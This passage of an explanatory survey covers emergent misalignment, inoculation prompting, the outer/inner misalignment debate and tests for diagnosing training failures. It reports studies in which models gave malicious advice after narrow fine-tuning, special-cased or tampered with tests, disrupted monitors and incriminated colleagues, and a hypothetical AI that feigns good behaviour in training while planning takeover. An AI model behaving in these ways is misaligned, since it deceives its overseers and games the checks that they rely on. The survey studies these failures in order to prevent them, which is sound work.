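| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent trained on the red cross and then the black one would therefore prefer a red ring to a black ring, even though its most recent goal was black. The full method also accounts for agents learning some features faster than others or confusing features with one another. A feature that is twice as easy to learn gains four times as much value from the same training.

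Brown and Young fitted 57 settings, shared by all agents, to a larger set of 298 agents. Settings fitted only to agents with one training stage also gave good predictions for agents with two. But a version of the method that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the differences. All the agents used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and each training history was run with a single random seed. The preference for shape over color is therefore probably a result of that kind of network rather than a general property of agents.

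### Insecure code and general malice

A language model has already learned far more than a maze agent when fine-tuning begins, and training it on a small dataset can change its behavior well outside the dataset's subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

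Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training answers contained secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. It also did not arise when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the flaws were not enough either. The effect seemed to depend on giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

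Other datasets besides insecure code have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

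The comparison with educational code doesn't hold in every model. Nadaf repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On the eight questions, the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds. The effect appears in some models, but its size and even its dependence on apparent intent vary.

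### Why the broad lesson can be easier

"Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit the training answers in these experiments. To learn the narrower rule, the model must learn both the bad behavior and a condition that switches it off outside code. If every training request is about code, learning that condition never improves the training score. The model may therefore not learn the narrower rule, even though the dataset's designers might expect it to because that rule stays closer to the examples.

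*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could learn to give harmful answers in one field only, but that this required an extra penalty for changing its behavior elsewhere. The general solution, giving harmful answers across fields, fit the training data more easily and was more robust to disturbances of the model. The result means that a broad rule can be the smaller change to a model that already has the relevant concepts, not that models always learn broad rules.

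Wang and colleagues reached a similar view through reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment appeared even though a reward is one number and contains much less information than a written example. They suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model may already represent it.

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of how this might work. On the *inference* account, bad answers are evidence about what sort of author would write them. Suppose a model initially treats "this author is careless about everyone's welfare" as 100 times as plausible as "this author is careless only about code". Training on six thousand examples that fit both descriptions equally well doesn't change that ratio. An educational request gives the bad answers an innocent explanation, which would account for the milder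 result in the original experiment. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behavior too, without any inference about the author.

Several experiments suggest that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature corresponded to a toxic character, or "persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection and found that stories of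 villains, domination and harmful agency activated these features.

Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the original model's internal activity, chosen because they distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, removing the extracted directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn it without the broad misalignment. Nadaf also found that spreading the same number of bad examples over four fields caused more broad misalignment than concentrating them in one. The inference account predicts this, because bad advice in several fields is stronger evidence of a generally careless author than bad advice in one.

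In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead instructed the original models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

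Converting the training data from medical advice into code and from code into advice, without changing its content, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If all such models shared a single "evil" direction, the two removals should have had similar effects.

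These results are strong evidence against a complete switch to a villainous character. They are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens features of certain characters, especially on prompts like the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is still an open question why narrow data generalize so broadly.

A model can generalize broadly from harmless training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, naming the telegraph as a recent invention. They also trained a model on the kindly goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the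 earlier Terminator. No training example contained those goals, so the model had to fill them in from what it had already learned about the films.

### The same answers under a different prompt

If a model generalizes from what its examples imply, changing the context should change what it learns from the same answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior to the training data, then testing the model without it.

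In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal letters. The training answers were identical in all three cases.

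The same method worked on insecure code. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. When tested without that instruction, the model was far less likely to give malicious answers to general questions, but it still wrote insecure code. Using a more specific instruction, that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors, also worked. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the errors had no such effect.

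Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, training on that word pushes the model strongly toward Spanish. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 99%, the loss is close to zero and training changes the model little. The instruction works like the early feature in gradient starvation, except that developers choose it and can remove it after training.

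A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught a small model that a named character speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was this character then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although the instruction didn't mention the language. The same test with a character who writes in capitals had a weaker effect.

Inoculation also helps explain the result with educational code, since a request for insecure code makes an insecure answer unsurprising. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational data behaved much like their inoculated models. Certain instructions at test time could still bring out broad misalignment in both. The training may have taught the models to behave badly only in some contexts, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

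How well inoculation works depends heavily on the instruction, and replacing even one word changed the results on insecure code. Earlier research found that inoculation works better when the instruction strongly produces the unwanted behavior, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to make the original models misbehave, possibly because those models refuse harmful requests. A developer also has to know which behavior to name before training starts.

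### Selecting a behavior that the model already has

Reinforcement learning can change a model by making one of its existing behaviors more common. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, rewarding correct answers under label A produced a model that answered as Alice under label A and refused under label B. Its final accuracy under label A was 63%, close to the 65% the original model scored before the researchers taught it to imitate Alice and Bob. The reinforcement learning therefore mostly recovered an old skill under label A and removed it under label B.

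The earlier formula for how the weights change follows from the average reward of the whole mixture. With w_i and r_i again the weight and average reward of behavior i, the mixture earns

r̄ = Σ w_i r_i, with w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j)

Training raises the average reward r̄ by moving each η_i in proportion to its effect on r̄, which is w_i(r_i − r̄). As r̄ rises, behaviors whose rewards were above it fall below it, until only those with the highest reward remain.

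The same formula explains why, when two behaviors earn equal rewards, training favors the one that started out more common. Suppose three behaviors have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first two earn the same reward, and the third earns less. By the time the third has shrunk to 1%, the first has grown to 78% and the second has fallen to 21%. The more common behavior gains because its weight multiplies its rate of change. This result depends on the training method. Under a variant called natural gradient ascent, the first two behaviors would keep their original ratio of five to three.

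Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 characters, each of whom answered questions under three of six labels and refused under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model almost always answered as the one character who accepted all three. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. The basic pattern also appeared in three other models, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. It was less consistent when the characters differed only in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, and the model sometimes switched languages and answered questions it should have refused.

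In these constructed cases, each behavior was distinct enough for the researchers to count. In an ordinary model, tendencies overlap and share parameters, so strengthening one may change the others instead of just replacing them. A forecast would need the number of such behaviors in an ordinary model and their starting weights, and the experiments don't show either.

### How well can anyone predict a new training run?

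In a small, controlled setting, Brown and Young could estimate a new maze agent's preferences fairly well from its training history, provided that they had studied similar agents with the same kind of network. Their method needs a list of the features that an agent might value. That list is short for colored shapes, but nobody has one for a language model trained on much of the internet.

For language models, the available forecasts cover only parts of the outcome. The distance measure used by Li and colleagues can rank prompts before fine-tuning by how harmful the answers are likely to be afterward. But the correlation of −0.73 applies to averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooth out much of the variation between individual prompts. When the researchers reworded a prompt or added random tokens to it, distance was almost useless, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. A more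 detailed predictor did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it required harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model. It can therefore predict how a model that has already been fine-tuned will respond to new wording, but not how a future fine-tuning run will turn out.

Nadaf tried to predict later changes from the first step of training by calculating how much that step would shift the model toward a misaligned answer on each test question. These estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts that later occurred, up to 375 steps into training. Most of this correlation reflected how easily any fine-tuning could change the model's answer to a given question, and the method also worked for educational code. It is better at identifying which answers will change than at telling harmful datasets from harmless ones.

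What such forecasts should predict is also somewhat uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. A single rate can also mix misalignment with a general loss of ability.

Developers can still look for warning signs once training is under way. In the models Wang and colleagues examined, the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from the others, and it sometimes rose before the models' answers to test questions showed any problem. If a developer catches the change, reversing it may take little extra training. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least on the questions the researchers asked.

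## Is the training signal or the generalization at fault?

When a system misbehaves, its developers have to decide whether to correct its labels and rewards or change what it learns from them. AI safety researchers call a failure *outer misalignment* if the reward doesn't capture what people want, and *inner misalignment* if the reward is right but the trained system pursues something else. Inner misalignment is roughly the same as goal misgeneralization. Some researchers doubt that most failures fit either description.

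### Scoring the behavior with the original reward

*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) begins with the usual test, which uses the original reward function to score the behavior of a system that acts competently but undesirably in a new setting. A high score means outer misalignment, and a low score means inner misalignment. By this test, the reward was at fault in the boat race but not in CoinRun.

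This works only if the original reward has a clear value in the new setting. Ngo objects that it often won't in the cases that matter most, where a system acts competently in a setting very different from its training. In an invented example, a robot trains in simulated rooms and earns a point for each object it puts on a shelf. In a real home, it puts the cat on a shelf. The reward is at fault if a cat counts as an object, and the generalization is at fault if it doesn't. The simulation contained no cats, so nothing in the training determines whether a cat counts.

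The test can also give a clear but useless answer. Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, mentions a grid world in the discussion of Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). The reward function gives 100 points for lava, but suppose no training map contains any. If the trained agent later walks across lava, it scores highly, so by the usual test the reward is at fault. But correcting the points for lava before training would have produced the same agent, because training never used that part of the reward.

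Ngo therefore proposes identifying the cause of the misbehavior by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it. If correcting a few training examples would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer misalignment. If the system's inductive bias toward the bad behavior is so strong that even large changes to the rewards would hardly have helped, the failure is inner misalignment. Ngo suggests that methods for tracing a model's outputs to individual training examples might make the required change measurable.

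Wang (2026) describes a failure that seems to come from the training signal. In a test environment called Countdown-Code, a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. A small fraction of tampering examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach models to cheat. Removing those examples would be easy and have a large effect.

In CoinRun, the generalization was at fault. No correction to the rewards in the original levels could have taught the agent to prefer the coin, but moving the coin in a few levels greatly reduced the problem. Changing the situations in which a system trains may therefore easily prevent a failure that is hard to fix through rewards.

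The boundary also shifts as training methods improve. Ngo notes that some researchers want to base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If that works, better rewards could prevent more failures, so more failures would count as outer misalignment. Ngo considers this an advantage of the definition, since a failure that developers can trace to the rewards is easier to fix.

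### A quiz about pull requests

In *Pop quiz*, Shah (2023) reports asking more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two imagined failures. In scenario 1, an AI system writes pull requests (proposed code changes) and earns a reward when human programmers merge them. Throughout training, the programmers correctly judge whether each request is useful and merge only those that are. After deployment, the system holds people captive and forces them to spend all day merging useless changes.

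Scenario 2 adds that the system noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into trusting it, while it was already planning to take over.

Most of the researchers called scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost all called scenario 2 inner misalignment. These answers conflict, because scenario 2 is scenario 1 with more information. If scenario 2 is clearly inner misalignment, scenario 1 must be either inner misalignment or undecided.

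Shah guesses that people respond to what a description emphasizes. Scenario 1 is mostly about the training process, while scenario 2 mentions the system's own thinking. But in most failures, a training process produces a bad system, which then does something harmful. The researchers might also have assumed that scenario 1 left out nothing important, and therefore that its system was not deceiving anyone. Shah finds this plausible but would bet against it. The poll was small and informal, and the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so Shah is less sure that they would be confused with time to think.

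Shah then considers three ways to sort failures properly. One compares the objective the designers have in mind, the objective they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the first two is outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is inner misalignment. Another uses only the feedback the system received in training. If any of it was bad, the failure is outer misalignment. If all of it was good and the system still went wrong, the failure is inner misalignment.

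The verdicts of both depend on a choice that the scenarios leave open:

| Method | Choice that has to be made | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare objectives | The objective is the quality of the request, as a programmer judges it | Inner | Inner |
| Compare objectives | The objective is the chance that a programmer merges the request | Outer | Outer |
| Check the feedback | Good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
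| Check the feedback | Good feedback rewards good outputs chosen for good reasons | Undecided | Outer |

None of the four rows matches the majority's answers. Shah rejects comparing objectives because it requires knowing what reward the system would have received in situations that never came up in training. Checking the feedback avoids that problem and makes it clearer what to fix, but developers still have to define good feedback, and their definition can reverse the diagnosis.

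The remaining approach, suggested by Ngo, is to classify failures by whether wrong rewards or inductive bias was the main cause. Shah thinks this is an improvement for informal reasoning but hard to make precise, because many failures have no single root cause. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) gives an example from a game of hide-and-seek between AI agents. The hiders exploited a glitch to throw a ramp that the seekers needed out of the play area. Researchers usually blame the reward, since it reinforced this behavior, but fixing the game's physics would also have prevented it.

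### Replies in defense of the distinction

In a reply to Shah, the researcher Steven Byrnes defends the distinction for systems whose rewards depend only on their external behavior. He counts both scenarios as inner misalignment for such systems, because training never rewarded the system for doing something its programmers didn't want. Byrnes accepts that the terms lose their meaning once rewards also depend on a system's thoughts, and he thinks developers should consider such rewards.

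Shah replies that this is the third row of the table, which gives clear answers when all the feedback is good. But most real failures will involve a mixture of good and bad feedback, and then someone has to decide how many pieces of bad feedback make a failure "outer". That objection seems right for classifying failures, but it doesn't affect Byrnes's point that rewarding unwanted behavior is a recognizable mistake that developers should avoid.

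The quiz also doesn't settle what a reward should be expected to cover, such as whether the reward for writing code should include a penalty for kidnapping. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests that people expect a narrow system to learn without being told that kidnapping is off limits, but expect the designers of a general system to deal with the possibility. It proposes deciding in advance which problems the reward function must handle and which the training process must handle.

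Researchers make this division differently. Wentworth argues that if a system does as well as possible in training and then fails in deployment, the training objective and environment were wrong for the purpose, so the failure is outer misalignment. On this view, CoinRun is an example. Ngo objects that training never matches deployment exactly, so in practice almost every problem would count as outer misalignment. After the discussion, Wentworth accepted that treating generalization errors as inner misalignment was a reasonable division, though with misleading names.

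The critics of Wentworth's definition also disagree with each other. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, asks whether the reward function would encourage good behavior given unlimited data. Shah asks instead whether it encourages good behavior on the training distribution. The reward for lava fails Hubinger's standard but passes Shah's. They all agree about what happened in each example, so much of the dispute is about words.

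### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) objects that the word "misgeneralization" covers two different problems. It describes two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful enough it locks people up and drugs them. The other never cared about happiness but had several other goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happened to balance in a way that made people happy. That balance breaks down in deployment.

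To repair the system with the wrong concept, developers have to correct that concept in extreme cases. The other system needs to care about one thing instead of a precarious mixture. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is a poor name for both problems, especially the mixture, because it suggests that the system extended a concept in the wrong direction. People who use contraception aren't misapplying a concept of evolutionary fitness, since evolution never gave their ancestors that concept.

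Defenders of the word reply that it describes behavior. A programmer can say that software behaved incorrectly and mean only that it didn't do what the programmer had planned. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which doesn't require the system to represent a goal. But Soares is right that labeling the behavior isn't enough to determine how to fix it. The same word describes the maze agent, which was drawn to both cheese and corners, and the CoinRun agent, which may never have learned to recognize coins.

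### Correct answers that taught a model to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which training on honest programs made a model cheat more, is a mixed case. Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini short programming tasks and showed it the tests each program was supposed to pass. One of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing that test.

The researchers first added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it did so 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and used another language model as a judge to select honest ones. They also read many of the answers themselves and removed two or three that the judge had wrongly accepted, leaving 146 examples. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on these examples.

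On fresh problems from the same source, the model trained with the instruction removed special-cased significantly more often than the original model. A copy trained with the instruction left in place special-cased less often than the original. The model's written reasoning, which was part of the training data, probably explains the difference. In that reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. With the instruction removed, the model was in effect learning to think about passing the tests without being asked.

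Training on the same data made both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after training. But every model cheated more than a copy trained with the instruction in place.

By the usual test, this is a failure of generalization, because the judge would have rejected the special-cased programs. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, unlike in CoinRun, where training lacked the situations that mattered. Every training example also showed an honest solution. If good feedback has to reward good reasons too, however, the training signal was at fault.

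Ngo's question about how much the signal would have to change is more informative. One of the researchers predicted that halving the share of examples that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. If so, filtering the reasoning would be a useful repair, whatever one calls the failure. But the prediction was untested, and the researchers had found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They consider it almost certain that reward hacking in the leading models has some other cause.

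### A flawed reward with wider effects

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which the reward was plainly wrong, but the model's misconduct went well beyond what was rewarded. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through additional training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used in production, where cheating could earn the reward, and the model learned to cheat. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizes the study as also finding strong and consistent misalignment in tests of other behavior, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

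The cheating earned a high reward, so it counts as outer misalignment. The wider misconduct is harder to classify because of the difficulty Ngo described. It isn't obvious what value a reward for passing coding tests would assign to a conversation with a malicious person, where there is no code to test.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with openly available models. In one version, they trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat, then on ordinary instructions, and then on programming problems where all three worked. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds. Two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, learned to cheat. The table shows how often they misbehaved afterwards.

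| Model and run | Average over six tests | Incriminating a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7 billion, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32 billion, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32 billion, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The misconduct was uneven, which the averages don't show. In the smaller model's first run, a single test accounts for about five sixths of the total. As a control, the researchers trained models the same way but with the cheats disabled. The larger model misbehaved significantly more than its control, which is evidence that the flawed reward contributed. The result for the smaller model is less clear because its control had also drifted toward misconduct.

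The documents may also have contributed. The larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, both misbehaved significantly more after being given them, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such increase.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding tasks without the documents, letting them discover the cheats themselves. Both learned to cheat often, including on unfamiliar tasks, especially ones similar to their training. But they scored about zero on the six tests of wider misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. Wider misconduct didn't appear even when a stern warning against cheating was added partway through training, so that the model would have to disobey it to earn the reward.

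Both models still became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks from reinforcement learning rather than a general disposition. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have changed the result.

How far cheating itself spreads also varies between models. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on cheating that did only minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating would do serious harm, although all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure. The effect was larger for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1-mini. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, described in *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models extended cheating to other coding problems much more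 readily than Qwen 3 models did.

A flawed reward can therefore lead to wider misconduct in one system and not in another, depending on the model and its earlier training. If the misconduct needed both the flawed signal and the way the model generalized from it, the question of which was at fault has no good answer. Developers don't need to answer it to prevent the misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. One was to prevent the cheating, which corrects the signal. The other two, more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, changed what the model learned while the cheating continued.

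### Choosing a repair

Shah recommends using the distinction to plan instead of trying to classify every failure. Developers would define good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would still behave badly. When they find one, they can add it to training or change the system's inductive bias. The objections don't apply to this use of the distinction, because it doesn't require anyone to name a single cause.

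To diagnose a particular failure, developers can ask whether better feedback on the situations already in training would have produced a better system. It would have in the warehouse's case B, but not in CoinRun, where the developers need new levels. In the experiment with correct answers, feedback on the final programs was already as good as it could be, so developers would have to change the reasoning or add the missing instruction. Where both kinds of repair would work, as in the Anthropic study, developers can choose the easier one or use both.

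A list of every contributing cause is less helpful for planning because, as a reply to *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* points out, it doesn't divide the safety problem into parts whose solutions would together solve the whole. The distinction between reward and generalization does divide the problem this way, but the division may be a bad one. Alex Turner, whose essay is summarized in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), criticizes the plan of writing a training objective that captures almost exactly what we want and then making an AI care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. A system might behave well even if its reward doesn't completely describe what people want.

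The choice of repair also depends on whether the system keeps learning after release. Ngo points out that if a few corrections can change its goals, better feedback during deployment can fix many failures, whatever their cause. If its goals resist thousands of corrections, developers have to get them right earlier. The same is true if the system could do irreversible harm in a few steps, such as disabling human control over its training, because even very good feedback would come too late.

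## Which tests tell the failures apart?

Developers usually discover a failure when a model that did well in training does badly in use. Any of the failures described so far can cause this, and six tests help to tell them apart. The early tests take little effort and need no theory about what the model learned. Their results also affect how to read the later ones. For example, wrong labels make every score based on them wrong.

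### Six tests, in order

1. Score the model on fresh examples from the same source. A large drop from the training score indicates overfitting.
2. Audit a random sample of labels or rewards against a written description of what the designers want. Look for errors that share a pattern and for accurate records of the wrong quantity.
3. Change a suspect feature and leave the rest of the example alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers on X-rays. If the output changes although the right answer hasn't, the model uses the feature.
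4. Retrain the model with several new seeds and compare the copies in the new setting. Differences are evidence of underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule it out.
5. Build cases in which candidate rules give different answers. Write down what each rule predicts before running the model.
6. Tune the model lightly on a few correct examples from the new setting, or reword its instructions. A quick gain suggests that it already had the ability, which is how Shah and colleagues define capability.

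The table shows what each failure predicts when it occurs alone.

| Failure | Fresh examples | Audit | Edited feature | New seeds | Separating cases | Light tuning | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Score falls | Clean | No consistent effect | Every copy's score falls | Errors follow no simple rule | Small gain | More examples, or a less close fit |
| Misspecified data | Score holds | Patterned errors or a poor proxy | Output follows whatever the faulty labels track | Copies agree | Answers match the faulty labels | Often a quick gain | Correct the labels or reward |
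| Spurious feature that raises the same-source score | Score holds | Clean | Output changes | Copies agree | Answers follow the feature | Gain, but a lower same-source score | Break the link in the data, or accept the lower score |
| Underspecification | Score holds | Clean | Output changes in some copies | Copies differ | Copies follow different rules | Quick gain in the copies that went wrong | Add separating cases to training, or choose a copy by stress test |
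| Wrong-but-consistent generalization | Score holds | Clean | Output changes | Copies usually agree | Answers follow one unintended rule | Quick gain | Add separating cases to training, or change the inductive bias |
| Capability failure | Score holds | Clean | No single feature explains the errors | Copies may agree or differ | Errors follow no simple rule | Slow gain | Train the missing skill |

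### An invented coding agent

In this invented example, a company trains a coding agent with reinforcement learning. Each training task has a written request, some existing code and a suite of tests that the agent can read and run. The agent earns a reward if its code passes the suite. Its code passes the tests on 92% of training tasks and 90% of new tasks from the same source. After release, reviewers judge that the agent does what the user asked in only 55% of tasks.

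The score falls by 37 points in all, but only 2 of those points are lost on fresh tasks from the training source, so overfitting can explain very little of the drop. With 500 fresh tasks, the margin of error on the 90% score is about 2.6 points, so even the 2-point gap could be chance.

The developers then audit 200 test suites and find 8 faulty ones, or 4%. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 2% and 8%. If faulty suites ruined only 4% of users' tasks, they would account for about 4 points. But the Countdown-Code experiments with tampering showed that a small share of bad examples can teach a wider habit. The developers should check whether the 8 faults have something in common, and retrain once without suites like them. If users' scores stay near 55%, faulty suites aren't the main cause.

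Five copies retrained with new seeds score between 54% and 56% on users' tasks. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone would produce a spread of that size, so the scores give no evidence that the copies learned rules of different quality. This counts against the kind of underspecification in which some copies generalize better than others. All five could still share a wrong rule, rely on a spurious feature or lack a skill.

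The developers can learn more from the same runs by checking which tasks each copy fails. If failures were independent, all five copies would fail together on about 2% of tasks. If all the copies followed one rule, they would fail together on nearly 45%. The actual rate will usually fall between these figures, because some tasks are hard for any agent.

Finally, the developers tune the agent on fifty further examples of users' tasks with good solutions. Its score on other users' tasks rises to 85%, which recovers 30 of the 35 points between 55% and the 90% it scores on fresh training-style tasks. Fifty examples are far too few to teach programming, so the agent probably had most of the necessary skill already. A wrong but consistent function is now the leading explanation. Changing any one of the figures would point elsewhere:

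| Figure changed | Leading diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 60% on fresh same-source tasks, not 90% | Overfitting, which would account for 32 of the 37 points |
| 40% of test suites faulty in the same way, not 4% | Misspecified reward |
| Retrained copies between 35% and 85%, not 54% and 56% | Underspecification |
| 58% after the fifty examples, not 85% | Capability failure |

### From a consistent function to a goal

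These figures don't show which function the agent learned. The coding agent behaves badly on users' tasks and seems to have kept its skills. For their own examples of goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also required that the system score nearly as well as possible in the new setting on some non-trivial task other than the intended one. The developers haven't yet found such a task for the coding agent.

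One candidate rule is "change the code until the existing tests pass, then stop". In training, the tests covered everything in the request, so following this rule would have earned the same reward as doing what the request asked. Many users' tests cover only part of what they ask for.

The developers can check this candidate by counting how many users' tasks have complete tests. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time when the tests cover the whole request and never otherwise. A score of 55% then implies that about 61% of users' tasks have complete tests. If the real share is 30%, the candidate is wrong or incomplete. The developers can also delete the test for one item in a training task and leave the request unchanged. An agent that follows the tests should stop doing that item.

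Other rules may predict some of the same results. For example, if users tend to put the tested items first, the agent might simply do whatever the request mentions first. New tasks that mention the untested item first would separate this rule from the first candidate. The developers should decide on the candidate rules before building these tasks.

For systems that choose between several objects, Brown and Young used a stricter standard of coherence. Their maze agents' scores imply that the log-odds of preferences add, so an agent that picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time each should pick A over C about 88% of the time. An agent that preferred C to A would have no consistent ranking, and calling any of the objects its goal would help little in predicting its choices.

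*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created separating cases for real coding models by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In one task, an altered test required the answer 3 where the correct answer was 2. A program could pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but on 2.9% of a comparable set of short algorithm problems.

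On another set of algorithm problems, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and report any flawed test. The strictest prompt lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, only to 33%. GPT-5 was evidently able to follow the specification, so its cheating wasn't a capability failure. It's less clear that passing tests was its goal, because the loosest prompt asked it both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests.

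### Two faults at once

The tests are easiest to interpret when only one thing is wrong. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the specification required. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking.

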